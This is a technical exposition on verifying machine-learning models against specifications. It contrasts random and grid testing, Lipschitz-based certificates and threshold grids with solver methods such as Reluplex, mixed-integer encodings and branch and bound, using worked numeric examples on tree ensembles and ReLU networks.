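Everything so far treats the model as a black box. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, construct a neural network for which this approach requires a very large number of tests. Each input is 0 or 1, and the specification requires the network to always output 0. One version has 10,000 inputs, but only two groups of them affect the output. Each 1 among the 1,000 inputs in group A adds 1,000 to a total, and each 1 among the 2,000 inputs in group B subtracts 2,000. The network outputs 1 if the total is positive.

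It therefore fails only when group A contains more than twice as many 1s as group B. A random input has about 500 in group A and 1,000 in group B, far below that ratio. By Czumaj and Sohler's bound, the chance of a failure is at most e^(−125), or about 5 × 10^(−55), so in practice random testing will never find one. Anyone who can read the weights can find a failure at once by setting every input in group A to 1 and every input in group B to 0.

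Czumaj and Sohler's general method picks a random subset of the inputs and of the network's internal units, and reads only the weights that connect them. It then subtracts a small safety margin from this smaller network's output and checks whether any input still makes it positive. The number of weights it needs does not grow with the size of the network, whereas the number of random inputs needed to detect the networks in their example grows exponentially. This advantage is only theoretical so far, because at the settings where they compare the two methods, the sample sizes in their proof come to more than 10^46 weights, far more than any real network has.

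The result is also not a certificate. The method separates networks that always output 0 from networks that are far from doing so, meaning that even changing a fixed share of the weights in each layer could not reduce their failures to a tiny share of all inputs. It may accept a network that falls between these two groups, and it has a small chance of error on networks within them. Deciding exactly whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. The method's independence from network size also depends on measuring failures under uniformly random inputs. Czumaj and Sohler prove that under an unknown distribution, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

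### Rare failures in billions of uses

If a failure has a probability of one in a billion per use, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. But in ten billion independent uses it will occur ten times on average, and the chance that it never occurs is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

By the rule of three, if N tests all pass, the average number of failures in M uses is below 3M/N, at 95% confidence. Bringing this average below one takes three tests per use. Bringing it below 0.01 takes 300 tests per use, or three trillion tests for ten billion uses. A small model that runs a million times a second could run them all in 35 days, but a simulator that takes one second per run would need about 95,000 years.

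### The break-even point between random tests and a solver

Suppose that each random test takes t seconds and that a solver would settle the question in T seconds. Random testing needs t × ln(1/δ)/p seconds to find a failure region of probability p with confidence 1 − δ. The solver is therefore quicker when

p < t × ln(1/δ)/T.

If the solver takes one hour and the required confidence is 95%, the break-even probability is about 8 in 10 billion when a test takes a microsecond and about 8 in 10,000 when it takes a second. Running the tests on a thousand machines at once divides both t and the break-even probability by a thousand. If the model has no failures, p is zero and the solver is the better choice for any finite T, because random testing can never establish that p is zero.

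Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, study a related trade-off between random and systematic testing of ordinary programs. They divide a program's inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none reveals an error, so one test is enough to check a whole group. Their random tester takes one unit of time per test but may repeat groups, while their systematic tester takes c units per test and never does. With 100 equal groups and c = 2, random testing is ahead at first, reaching 55% of the inputs after 80 units, against 40% for systematic testing. After 160 units, both have reached about 80%.

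Böhme and Paul prove that, for any program, a systematic tester is slower on average at settling a share x of the inputs if each of its tests takes more than roughly 1/(e × x × (1 − x)) times as long as a random test. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the limit for a systematic test is 41 milliseconds at x = 90%, about 370 milliseconds at 99% and about six minutes at 99.999%. Slow analysis therefore becomes easier to justify as x approaches 100%. A systematic tester can stay under the limit and still be slower on average. With groups of equal size, for example, it must take less than 47 milliseconds per test to be faster at 99%. The systematic tester is also an idealisation, because it knows the groups without error, and a real solver's running time can be hard to predict.

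Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when those are likely to discover more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, it roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. A tester with a solver can do something similar by first running random tests for about as long as the solver is likely to need. Common failures then turn up early, and if none does, running the solver as well takes about twice as long in total as running it alone.

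## Assumptions that turn a grid into a proof

A certificate needs more information than the tested outputs provide. This can be a limit on how steeply the model's output changes, the thresholds written into the model, or the fact that the model can only receive a limited number of different inputs. With any of these, a grid can amount to a proof, although it often requires too many tests to be practical.

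### A bump that every test misses

Suppose that the specification requires f(x) ≤ 0 and that a model f passes at every one of N tested inputs. Choose any untested input z, and let r be its distance from the nearest tested input. A second model can then add a bump of height H around z:

g(x) = f(x) + H × max(0, 1 − ‖x − z‖/r),

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between x and z. The bump falls to zero at distance r, so g and f give the same output at every tested input. If H is larger than −f(z), then g(z) is above zero and g fails at z. When f is continuous, so is g, which means that continuity alone does not protect the tester.

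For example, suppose f is −0.1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and we test it at 101 evenly spaced points. If we add a bump of height 0.2 at 0.505, halfway between two grid points, then r is 0.005. The new model still passes all 101 tests but fails between 0.5025 and 0.5075. Ordinary neural networks can contain such a bump. Many are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and three extra units are enough to produce this bump.

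More tests or a cleverer search cannot remove the problem. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that for any search method, including random ones, and any number of tests, there is a function with a finite Lipschitz constant whose maximum the method underestimates by an arbitrarily large amount, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Because knowing that the constant is finite is not enough, the tester needs a number for it.

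### Margins and a known Lipschitz constant

The bump in the example rises by 0.2 over a distance of 0.005, a slope of 40. If the tester knew that the model's slope never exceeded 10, the output could rise by at most 0.05 between a grid point and the midpoint of the gap. Starting from −0.1, it could not reach zero, so the 101 tests would prove that there is no failure region.

The general argument is just as short. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the model, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two inputs, and let ρ be the grid's covering distance. The *margin* at a tested input is −f(x), the amount by which the output could rise before the model failed. Suppose that every grid point passes with a margin of at least Lρ. Any input x in the domain has some grid point y within distance ρ, so

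f(x) ≤ f(y) + L‖x − y‖ ≤ −Lρ + Lρ = 0.

The model therefore meets the specification at every input. If the specification applies only in a premise region, the grid needs to cover only that region.

For example, if L = 10 and the margin is 0.1, every input must lie within 0.1/10 = 0.01 of a tested one. Distance here is measured in the *maximum norm*, which is the largest difference along any single feature. Cubic cells of side 0.02, each tested at its centre, achieve this with 50 cells per feature. Four features require 50^4 = 6.25 million tests, which take about six seconds at a million per second. Ten features require about 10^17 tests, which take about 3,100 years at the same rate.

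The constant and the distance must use the same norm. If L = 10 held for ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of a ten-feature cell would be within 0.01 of its centre only if its sides were at most about 0.006, so the grid would need about 10^22 points. Halving the margin also doubles the number of cells needed per feature. A model whose output just touches zero somewhere meets the specification, but in general no grid is fine enough to prove it this way.

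### Why better placement cannot remove the cost

*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) restates a classical limit on finding a function's lowest value to within ε using only evaluations of the function. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, the worst case requires as many evaluations as the smallest number of balls of radius ε/L that cover the domain, or one fewer. Evaluating the function at the centres of those balls, which Benning calls a naive grid search, is therefore as good as any other method in the worst case.

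The same reasoning shows that too few tests cannot certify the absence of failures. Suppose a model returns −m at every input tested, and there are too few tests for balls of radius m/L around them to cover the domain. Then some input z lies at a distance r greater than m/L from every test. A bump of slope L around z raises the output there by Lr, which is more than m. A model with this bump therefore fails at z but still returns −m at every test, so the tester cannot distinguish it from a model that returns −m everywhere and has no failures. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because all the results are the same.

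In the example with L = 10 and a margin of 0.1, each test covers a cube of side 0.02. Filling the unit cube takes at least 50^d of these cubes, where d is the number of features, so any method that uses only the model's outputs needs at least 6.25 million tests for four features. This limit applies to random draws, low-dispersion sets and directed search, but not to a solver, which works from the model's formula.

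Computing the model's gradient at each tested input does not help either, because, as Benning points out, a bump can be flat at every one of those inputs, making all the gradients zero. A bound on how fast the gradient changes does help. If L is that bound, instead of a bound on how fast the output changes, the number of evaluations grows like (L/ε)^(d/2) instead of (L/ε)^d. With ten features and L/ε = 100, this reduces the number from 10^20 to 10^10, ignoring constant factors, but it still grows exponentially with the number of features.

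Finding a function's maximum can be far easier than certifying it. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies methods that must also prove how close they are to the maximum. In its nuclear engineering example, a simulation returns a number that rises with the hazard, and a safety authority may want a guaranteed worst case. For a constant function, one evaluation finds the maximum, since every input attains it. Certifying that maximum to within ε takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations, where L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the number of input dimensions, because the function might have a bump between the evaluated points.

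Most models are not constant, and a method that adapts its spacing can save a great deal. With L = 10, a test with a margin of 1 rules out failures in a cube of side 0.2, which would contain 10,000 cells of the fine grid with four features and ten billion with ten. Bachoc and colleagues analyse an algorithm that repeatedly splits the cell where the output could still be highest. When the smallest margin in the domain is ε, their result implies that the number of tests needed for a certificate is at most proportional to

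∫ dx / margin(x)^d,

an average over the domain in which the places with small margins dominate. They also prove that no method with valid certificates can do much better on any given function, unless the assumed L is very close to the true one. The savings can still fall short. With ten features, a fine grid over only 1% of the domain has about 10^15 points.

These limits matter for a certificate, which has to exclude rare and narrow failures, even if the functions behind them are contrived. Malherbe and Vayatis describe the functions behind their own lower bound as spikes that are almost constant elsewhere, and consider them of little practical interest. Benning similarly argues that a function chosen at random is unlikely to have a lowest value that is so hard to find. This is a good reason to discount the limits when looking for a near-best setting, if missing an unusual one is acceptable.

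### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A network's weights give an upper limit on L. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU to each result. In straight-line distance, the matrix can stretch the gap between two inputs by at most its *spectral norm* (its largest singular value), and ReLU never widens a gap. The stretching factors of successive layers multiply, so L is at most the product of the spectral norms, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this arguably the most popular bound for large networks in practice, because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be much too high.

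The product of the layer norms is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and leaves another unchanged, and a second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they multiply each feature by only 10. ReLU units that output zero reduce the stretching further, and the product doesn't account for this either.

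These errors grow with the number of layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained networks with two inputs, for which a fine grid search gives a good estimate of L. For a four-layer network, the product was 33 and the grid estimate 6.6. For a ten-layer network, the product was 19,248 and the grid estimate 17.1, so a Lipschitz certificate based on the product would need more than 1,100 times as many cells along each input, and over a million times as many points in total, than the grid estimate would imply. Their improved method reduced the bound for the ten-layer network to 2,463. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and their method gave about 5 million.

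Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) show in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation for every network, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They also give an exact method that takes exponential time in the worst case, and use it to measure the errors of faster methods. They tested it on small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, within small boxes of inputs, and on ten-input networks trained on synthetic data, over the whole unit cube.

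| Method | Average error, handwritten digits | Average error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope at random inputs | 42% too low | 33% too low |
| CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled slopes | 37% too low | 28% too high |
| Simplified version of the exact method | 39% too high | 362% too high |
| Product of layer norms | 213% too high | 997% too high |

On the synthetic data, the product is about 11 times the true constant, so a ten-feature grid based on it would need 11 times as many cells per feature, or about 25 billion times as many points in total. The exact method took 39 seconds on average for these networks, but it is itself a solver. Jordan and Dimakis describe it as an extension of existing verification methods, which encode how a network computes its output, to also encode how its slopes are computed. A tester who can run it could probably have checked the specification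 directly, without a grid.

Estimating L from tests again relies on the tested points to rule out failures between them. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that evaluating a finite sample gives a lower bound on L, but a certificate needs an upper bound. If the true constant is 10 and the estimate is 42% too low, the tester will accept a covering distance of 0.017 for a margin of 0.1, although the output can rise by 0.17 over that distance. The estimate can be even further off when a bump is hidden between the tested points, because its steep sides are hidden there too. In the example with 101 tests, all the outputs are −0.1, so the estimated L is zero, while the true constant is 40.

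Developers can also keep L small by limiting each layer's norm during training, as Scaman and Virmaux report for some image-generating networks. If no layer has a norm above 1, L is at most 1 in straight-line distance. For a margin of 0.1, the grid then needs 10,000 points with four features and about 10^12 with ten. However, this limits the network to functions that change slowly.

### Grids that follow the model's thresholds

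A decision-tree ensemble has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its output is constant. In the two-input earthquake model, with an acceleration of 0.5, the output is 0.5 for depths slightly less than 5.2 metres and −0.2 at 5.2 metres. The output changes by 0.7 over an arbitrarily short distance, so no fixed multiple of the distance can bound the change.

The thresholds themselves provide a different proof. Between two neighbouring thresholds on a feature, every comparison in every tree has the same result, so the output is constant. If the tester cuts each feature at all of the model's thresholds, and also at any values where the specification begins or ends, one test in each of the resulting cells is exhaustive. For the earthquake model, the premise region starts at 5 metres and the thresholds are at 5.2 metres and 0.45, which gives four cells:

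| Depth tested | Acceleration tested | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | pass |
| 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | fail |
| 5.6 | 0.4 | −0.9 | pass |
| 5.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | pass |

Four tests find the failure that the uniform grid of 91 points missed. If the specification applied only above 5.2 metres, the last two tests would be a complete proof. A uniform grid can also give a complete proof if its spacing along each feature is smaller than the narrowest interval between neighbouring thresholds, but confirming this requires reading the thresholds.

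A feature with K different cuts has K + 1 intervals, and the number of cells is the product of these numbers over all features. Suppose an ensemble has 100 trees with seven comparisons each, all at different thresholds. If the 700 thresholds are spread evenly over four features, there are 176^4 cells, or about 960 million, and testing them all at a million model runs per second takes 16 minutes. If they are spread evenly over ten features, there are 71^10 cells, or about 3 × 10^18, and the same test would take about 100,000 years. Many of these cells lead to the same leaves in all 100 trees, but a cell-by-cell test still runs the model on each one.

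With some kinds of structure, a proof needs very few tests. If a model's output f(x) never falls when any feature increases, its highest value over a box is at the corner where every feature is at its maximum. If one test shows that f(x) ≤ 0 at that corner, then f(x) ≤ 0 throughout the box. The tester must know from the model's formula or design that the output never falls as a feature increases.

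### Testing every possible input

Testing every combination can be practical for a model whose inputs take only a few values each, and it requires no assumption about the model's shape. An 8-bit sensor reading has 256 possible values, so a model that reads three sensors has 256^3, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. At a million runs per second, testing them all takes 17 seconds. Adding a fourth sensor raises the time to 72 minutes. Two unrestricted 32-bit numbers have 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, combinations, which is far too many to test.

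Unlike many solver proofs, such a test runs the deployed program itself, so it accounts for the program's rounding. But it must cover every input the model can receive. If the software averages two successive readings before passing the result to the model, values halfway between the 8-bit steps can occur. If the model's output also depends on earlier readings, the test must cover combinations of readings, which multiplies the number of cases.

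Digital images are also made of 8-bit values, and Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, used this fact to justify an early exhaustive search. Their tool starts from one image and a region around it in which a person would see the same object. It applies small changes, called manipulations, one after another until it has covered the region, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the network's classification changes.

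The search amounts to a proof for the whole region only if the manipulations are *minimal*, meaning that no smaller step within a manipulation would reveal a change of class that its two end points do not show. For pixels, a step of one unit is minimal because there is no image in between. But if each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image can stay the same or move one unit up or down, there are 3^784 images, or about 10^374. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an exhaustive search in unit steps is impractical, so their tool takes larger steps, changes only selected values and also works on the network's internal layers.

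One of their examples shows how larger steps can miss a change of class. They trained a network with two inputs to separate the points above a curve from those below it, with over 99% accuracy. Around one input, they tested a square with sides of length 2 at nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine had the same class, although the square contained points of the other class. The tool found a change of class only when it took finer steps in the network's first internal layer.

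For a network that reads handwritten digits, the tool changed up to 150 of the 21,632 values in the first internal layer, in steps of 1. Unlike pixels, those values do not move in whole units, so the argument from 8-bit images no longer rules out a change of class between steps. Huang and colleagues say that checking whether a set of manipulations is minimal is generally intractable for deep networks. So when the tool reports that a region is safe, the result depends on the unverified assumption that the class does not change between steps.

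## How a solver reasons about every input at once

A solver works from the model's formula, so it can draw conclusions about many inputs at once. For example, in a decision tree, the condition that the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres rules out every branch for shallower groundwater, whatever the other features are. The solver then has to check only the remaining branches, each of which covers infinitely many inputs.

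### Turning a specification into a query

The solver searches for a failure using a query that combines the limits of the input domain, the model's formula, the specification's condition and the negation of the specification's output requirement. For the groundwater specification, the solver checks whether any input in the domain has a depth above 5 metres and produces an output above zero.

In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues write such a query for a neural network by giving each unit two variables, one for the number that enters it and one for the number that leaves it. A solution must assign values to all these variables at once, so it contains a failing input and every step of the calculation from that input to the failing output.

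A solver returns one of three standard answers. "Satisfiable" means that some input meets all the constraints and is therefore a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input does, which certifies that the domain contains no failure. "Timed out" leaves the question open even if the solver has already ruled out most of the domain, because a failure may be in the rest.

### Decision trees as if-then-else terms

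Each comparison in a decision tree becomes an if-then-else term in the formula. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees. Besides groundwater depth and peak ground acceleration, they use the distance in kilometres to the nearest free face, such as a river bank:

- Tree 1: if depth < 2.5, then (if acceleration < 0.42, then 0.3, else 0.5), else (if acceleration < 0.42, then −0.1, else 0.05).
- Tree 2: if distance < 1, then 0.2, else −0.3.

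The model adds the two results and predicts sliding if the sum is above zero. Tree 1 has four leaves and tree 2 has two, so there are eight combinations. A depth above 5 metres is also above 2.5 metres, so the specification's condition removes the leaves 0.3 and 0.5 from tree 1. Four combinations remain:

| Acceleration | Distance | Sum | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.42 | below 1 km | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 | fails |
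| 0.42 or more | below 1 km | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 | fails |
| below 0.42 | 1 km or more | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 | holds |
| 0.42 or more | 1 km or more | 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25 | holds |

The solver can stop at the first failing combination. In Kumar's example, it returns a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 kilometres and an acceleration of 0.45, for which the output is 0.25. From this one combination, a reader can't tell that the model fails at every distance below 1 kilometre when the groundwater is deep.

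If the leaf 0.2 in tree 2 were −0.06 instead, the query would be unsatisfiable. The largest remaining leaves would add up to 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. This single addition would rule out all four combinations, so no input with deep groundwater could produce a positive output.

This kind of reasoning matters more as the number of trees grows. The 100 trees in Kumar's main model have 2,380 leaves in total. Choosing one leaf from each tree could give up to about 10^137 combinations, although most contain leaves whose conditions contradict each other. The formula lists each tree once and adds the results, so it contains only the 2,380 leaves. When a solver rejects a partial choice of leaves, it saves work by also rejecting every combination that includes that choice.

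Trees can also be written for a *mixed-integer solver*, which handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use one to find the smallest change to an input that alters a model's prediction. They give each comparison a variable that is 1 if true and 0 if false. Each leaf also has a variable, and the leaf variables of a tree must add up to 1. Further inequalities ensure that the comparisons lead to the leaf with the value 1. The model's output is then the sum of each leaf's number times its variable.

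The comparisons must also be consistent with each other. Any depth below 2.5 metres is also below 5 metres, so the variable for "depth < 2.5" can be at most the variable for "depth < 5". The groundwater specification sets the "depth < 5" variable to 0, so the "depth < 2.5" variable must also be 0, and the leaves 0.3 and 0.5 drop out of the sum.

A query can also compare two inputs. Kumar requires that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk, so a counterexample is a pair of sites that differ only in acceleration, where the more strongly shaken site has the lower output. The direct query contains two copies of the model. The solver took 480 seconds to prove this rule for a version of the model that Kumar had trained to obey it. Checking each of the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total and also proves the rule, because if no tree's output falls as acceleration rises, the sum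 of the outputs cannot fall either. If one tree's output does fall, the other trees may offset the drop, so the solver has to examine the trees together.

### Two linear cases for each ReLU unit

A ReLU network needs a different treatment because its output can vary continuously. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is at least 0, the unit is *active* and outputs z. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs 0. The unit is linear in both cases, so once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, the whole network is linear and the query becomes a list of linear inequalities.

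Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

f(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) − 0.6,

and suppose that the specification requires f(x) ≤ 0. The network has one ReLU unit, so there are two cases:

- If the unit is inactive, then x ≤ 0.5 and f(x) = x − 0.6. A failure would require x > 0.6, which contradicts x ≤ 0.5.
- If the unit is active, then x ≥ 0.5 and f(x) = x − (2x − 1) − 0.6 = 0.4 − x. A failure would require x < 0.4, which contradicts x ≥ 0.5.

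Both cases are impossible, so the query is unsatisfiable and the specification holds for every x in the domain.

With many variables, the contradictions are harder to see, but a linear solver can find them with a standard algorithm, the *simplex method*. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the variables to bring them within their limits. If it succeeds, the case has a solution. The case has no solution if a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction needed without breaking their own limits. The solver then closes the case.

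A network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n combinations of cases. For 300 units, this is about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that delays choosing between cases. It gives each unit separate variables for its input and output, and at first doesn't require the output to equal the ReLU of the input. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times.

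Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The solver must determine whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the output of the ReLU(x) unit to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so the solver raises the input to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The other unit now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is correct for a ReLU. The solver has found a solution without splitting either unit.

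When the solver has to split a unit, each choice narrows the ranges of other variables. If the narrowed range of another unit's input is entirely positive or entirely negative, the solver doesn't need to split that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest. If the solver split a fixed set of 30 units in a 300-unit network, it would have at most 2^30 combinations to check, or about a billion, instead of 2^300.

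ReLU units can also go into a mixed-integer solver. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding in which each unit has an input z, an output y, an extra variable s and a switch b that is 0 or 1:

z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − b), s ≤ Mb.

Here M is at least as large as the absolute value of any input the unit can receive. When b is 0, s must be 0, so y = z and the unit is active. When b is 1, y must be 0, so z = −s and the unit is inactive. A suitable M is certain to exist only if every feature has a limited range, which is one reason to specify the input domain as a box.

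### Branch and bound

A solver can often show that a region is safe without working out exactly what the model does there. It is enough to find an upper bound on the output and to show that this bound does not exceed the limit in the specification. *Branch and bound* repeats three steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output over the current region.
2. If the bound meets the specification, discard the region, because it cannot contain a failure.
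3. Otherwise, run the model at a promising input in the region. If the model fails there, return that input as a counterexample. If it doesn't, split the region and repeat the steps on each part.

The one-unit network f(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) − 0.6 shows how this works. A simple way to bound f over an interval is to take the largest value of x and the smallest value of ReLU(2x − 1), even though they may occur at different inputs. Over the whole domain this gives 1 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.4, which does not settle the question. The solver therefore splits the domain in half and continues:

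| Interval of x | Upper bound on f(x) | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.15 | split |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.1 | discard |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.025 | split |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | −0.1 | discard |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | −0.0375 | discard |
| 0.5625 to 0.625 | −0.1 | discard |

The five discarded intervals cover the domain, and each has a proof that covers every input inside it, so together they form a certificate. They resemble the cells of a grid that is fine only where it needs to be. One cell is enough for the interval from 0 to 0.5, but the solver needs cells of width 1/16 just above 0.5. If all the cells were the same width, the same proof would need 16.

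Splitting boxes has two weaknesses. First, with many features, the number of boxes can grow as fast as the number of grid points. Halving the range of each of ten features once turns one box into 1,024. Second, like testing on ever finer grids, splitting may never settle the question if the output just touches the limit. If the constant in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the highest output would be exactly 0, at x = 0.5. The specification f(x) ≤ 0 would still hold, but the bound for any interval from 0.5 to 0.5 + h would be h, which is above zero however small the interval is.

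Splitting the ReLU unit instead of the interval avoids both problems here. With the constant 0.5, if the unit is inactive, then x ≤ 0.5 and f(x) = x − 0.5, and if it is active, then x ≥ 0.5 and f(x) = 0.5 − x. f(x) cannot be positive in either case, so these two cases complete the proof.

### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Wu and colleagues use a *relaxation*, which replaces each ReLU unit with a few linear inequalities that allow all its true outputs and some false ones. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the inequalities for its output y are

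y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these constraints describe a triangle. Its two lower sides are the true ReLU function, and its upper side is a straight line between the function's two end points. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5. The encoding with a switch gives the same triangle if the limits M match l and u and the switch can take any value from 0 to 1.

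In the one-unit network, the input to the unit is z = 2x − 1, and the network's output is f(x) = x − y − 0.6. Within the triangle, the output is highest when y takes its smallest permitted value, which lies on the true function. The upper bound is therefore exact, at −0.1, and it proves the whole domain safe without splitting. The relaxation succeeds because it keeps the link between x and y, which the simpler bound leaves out.

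In larger networks, the false outputs in the triangles can add up to a *false alarm*, in which the relaxed network fails at an input where the real one does not. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two layers of ReLU units. The specification requires the output plus 2.5 to be at least 0, so a positive lower bound on this sum proves safety.

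The bound for the whole domain is −2.1. The solver runs the real network on the input that the relaxation returns, finds no failure, and splits one unit into its active and inactive cases. Both cases also produce false alarms, so the solver splits each again. Two of the four new cases have a bound of 0.4 and are safe. Another has a bound of −0.3 and is a false alarm. The last has a bound of −1.4, and the real network does fail at the input that the relaxation returns. The solver reports this input as a counterexample and stops without settling the case with the bound of −0.3.

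Zhang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, this procedure is sound and complete. It is sound because every bound allows for all the true outputs, and the active and inactive cases together cover every input. It is complete because a network has finitely many units. Once the solver has split them all, the network is linear in each remaining case, so no approximation is left to cause a false alarm.

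### How current verifiers save work

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, by Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), describes branch and bound as the basis of most modern neural-network verifiers. These programs differ mainly in how they compute bounds, which case they examine next and what information they store.

The order in which the solver examines cases matters most when the model has a failure. Zhang and colleagues first examine the cases where a counterexample seems most likely, judging by how far the bound falls short and how many units the solver has already split. In tests on 690 problems with image classifiers, this made verification up to 80 times faster than existing methods, with the largest gain on problems that ended with a counterexample. If the model has no failures, the solver has to close every case anyway, so a better order saves little.

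Wu and colleagues add a directed search to the solver. Any solution of the relaxed query gives each unit an input z and an output y, and the unit's error is the smaller of y − z and y. This error is zero only if y is the correct output. If the errors of all units sum to zero, the solution is a real counterexample. The search switches units between their active and inactive cases to reduce this sum. It sometimes accepts a switch that increases the sum, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The search runs inside a complete solver, which can still split the units into cases if the search finds nothing.

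A solver can also record why a case was impossible. Suppose it has split eight units in succession and then finds a contradiction that follows from the first five choices alone. As Katz and colleagues explain, it can go straight back to the fifth choice without trying the alternatives for the sixth, seventh and eighth.

Elsaleh and colleagues extend this idea by reusing results from one query in later ones. If the solver has shown that one unit cannot be active while another is inactive anywhere in a box, the same combination is impossible in every box inside it. A tester looking for the largest safe region around an input runs many queries, with boxes of different sizes. In the team's experiments, reusing results when a later query narrowed an earlier one made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

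### A narrow failure interval in a three-unit network

A bump built from three ReLU units, like the one that 101 grid tests missed, shows why a narrow failure region need not make a solver's task harder. For an input x between 0 and 1, let

t(x) = (2/w) × [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − w/2) + ReLU(x − a − w)].

The function t(x) is a triangular bump, entirely inside the domain, that starts at a, rises to 1 at a + w/2 and returns to 0 at a + w. Suppose the model fails when t(x) is above 0.5. The failure interval then runs from a + w/4 to a + 3w/4. Its width is w/2, so a grid needs about 2/w points to guarantee a hit. This is 200 points if w is 0.01, and two billion if w is a billionth.

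The solver has three units to consider, which would give eight combinations of cases if they were independent. But the units become active in a fixed order as x increases, so only four combinations are possible:

| Range of x | Active units | t(x) | Inputs where t(x) > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below a | none | 0 | none |
| a to a + w/2 | one | 2(x − a)/w | x > a + w/4 |
| a + w/2 to a + w | two | 2 − 2(x − a)/w | x < a + 3w/4 |
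| above a + w | three | 0 | none |

The solver can find a counterexample in either of the two middle rows. There are four rows whatever the value of w, so making the failure interval a million times narrower adds no cases. If the specification instead allowed outputs up to 1, the same four cases would provide a certificate.

Sälzer and Lange prove a general version of this result. For networks with at most a fixed number of ReLU units, an algorithm can settle every such query in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the specification. The width w affects this size only through the number of digits in the weights, and a billionth takes only a few more digits to write than a hundredth.

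The solver's advantage over a grid is larger with several features. Suppose a model has four features, each with its own bump of this kind, and fails when the bumps add up to more than 3.5. With w = 0.01, a grid needs about 4 × 10^11 points to guarantee a hit, which would take almost five days at a million runs per second. With w = 0.001, it needs 10,000 times as many. For either value of w, the solver has to handle only 12 units and at most 4^4 = 256 linear pieces, most of which it can rule out quickly. No bump exceeds 1, so the sum can exceed 3.5 only if every bump is above 0.5. This excludes the two flat pieces of each bump and leaves 2^4 = 16 combinations, all of which contain a counterexample.

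Very narrow bumps are hard to compute accurately because the weights grow as w shrinks. When w is 10^(−6), the weights on the three units are 2 million, −4 million and 2 million. The output is then a small difference between large numbers, and rounding can change it substantially. Inputs also have limited precision. In the 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10^(−8) apart. If w is 10^(−7), the failure interval is narrower than that gap and may contain no number that the deployed model can receive. A solver that uses exact arithmetic would still return a counterexample in that interval, even if the model could never receive it as an input.

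### Exponential time in the worst case

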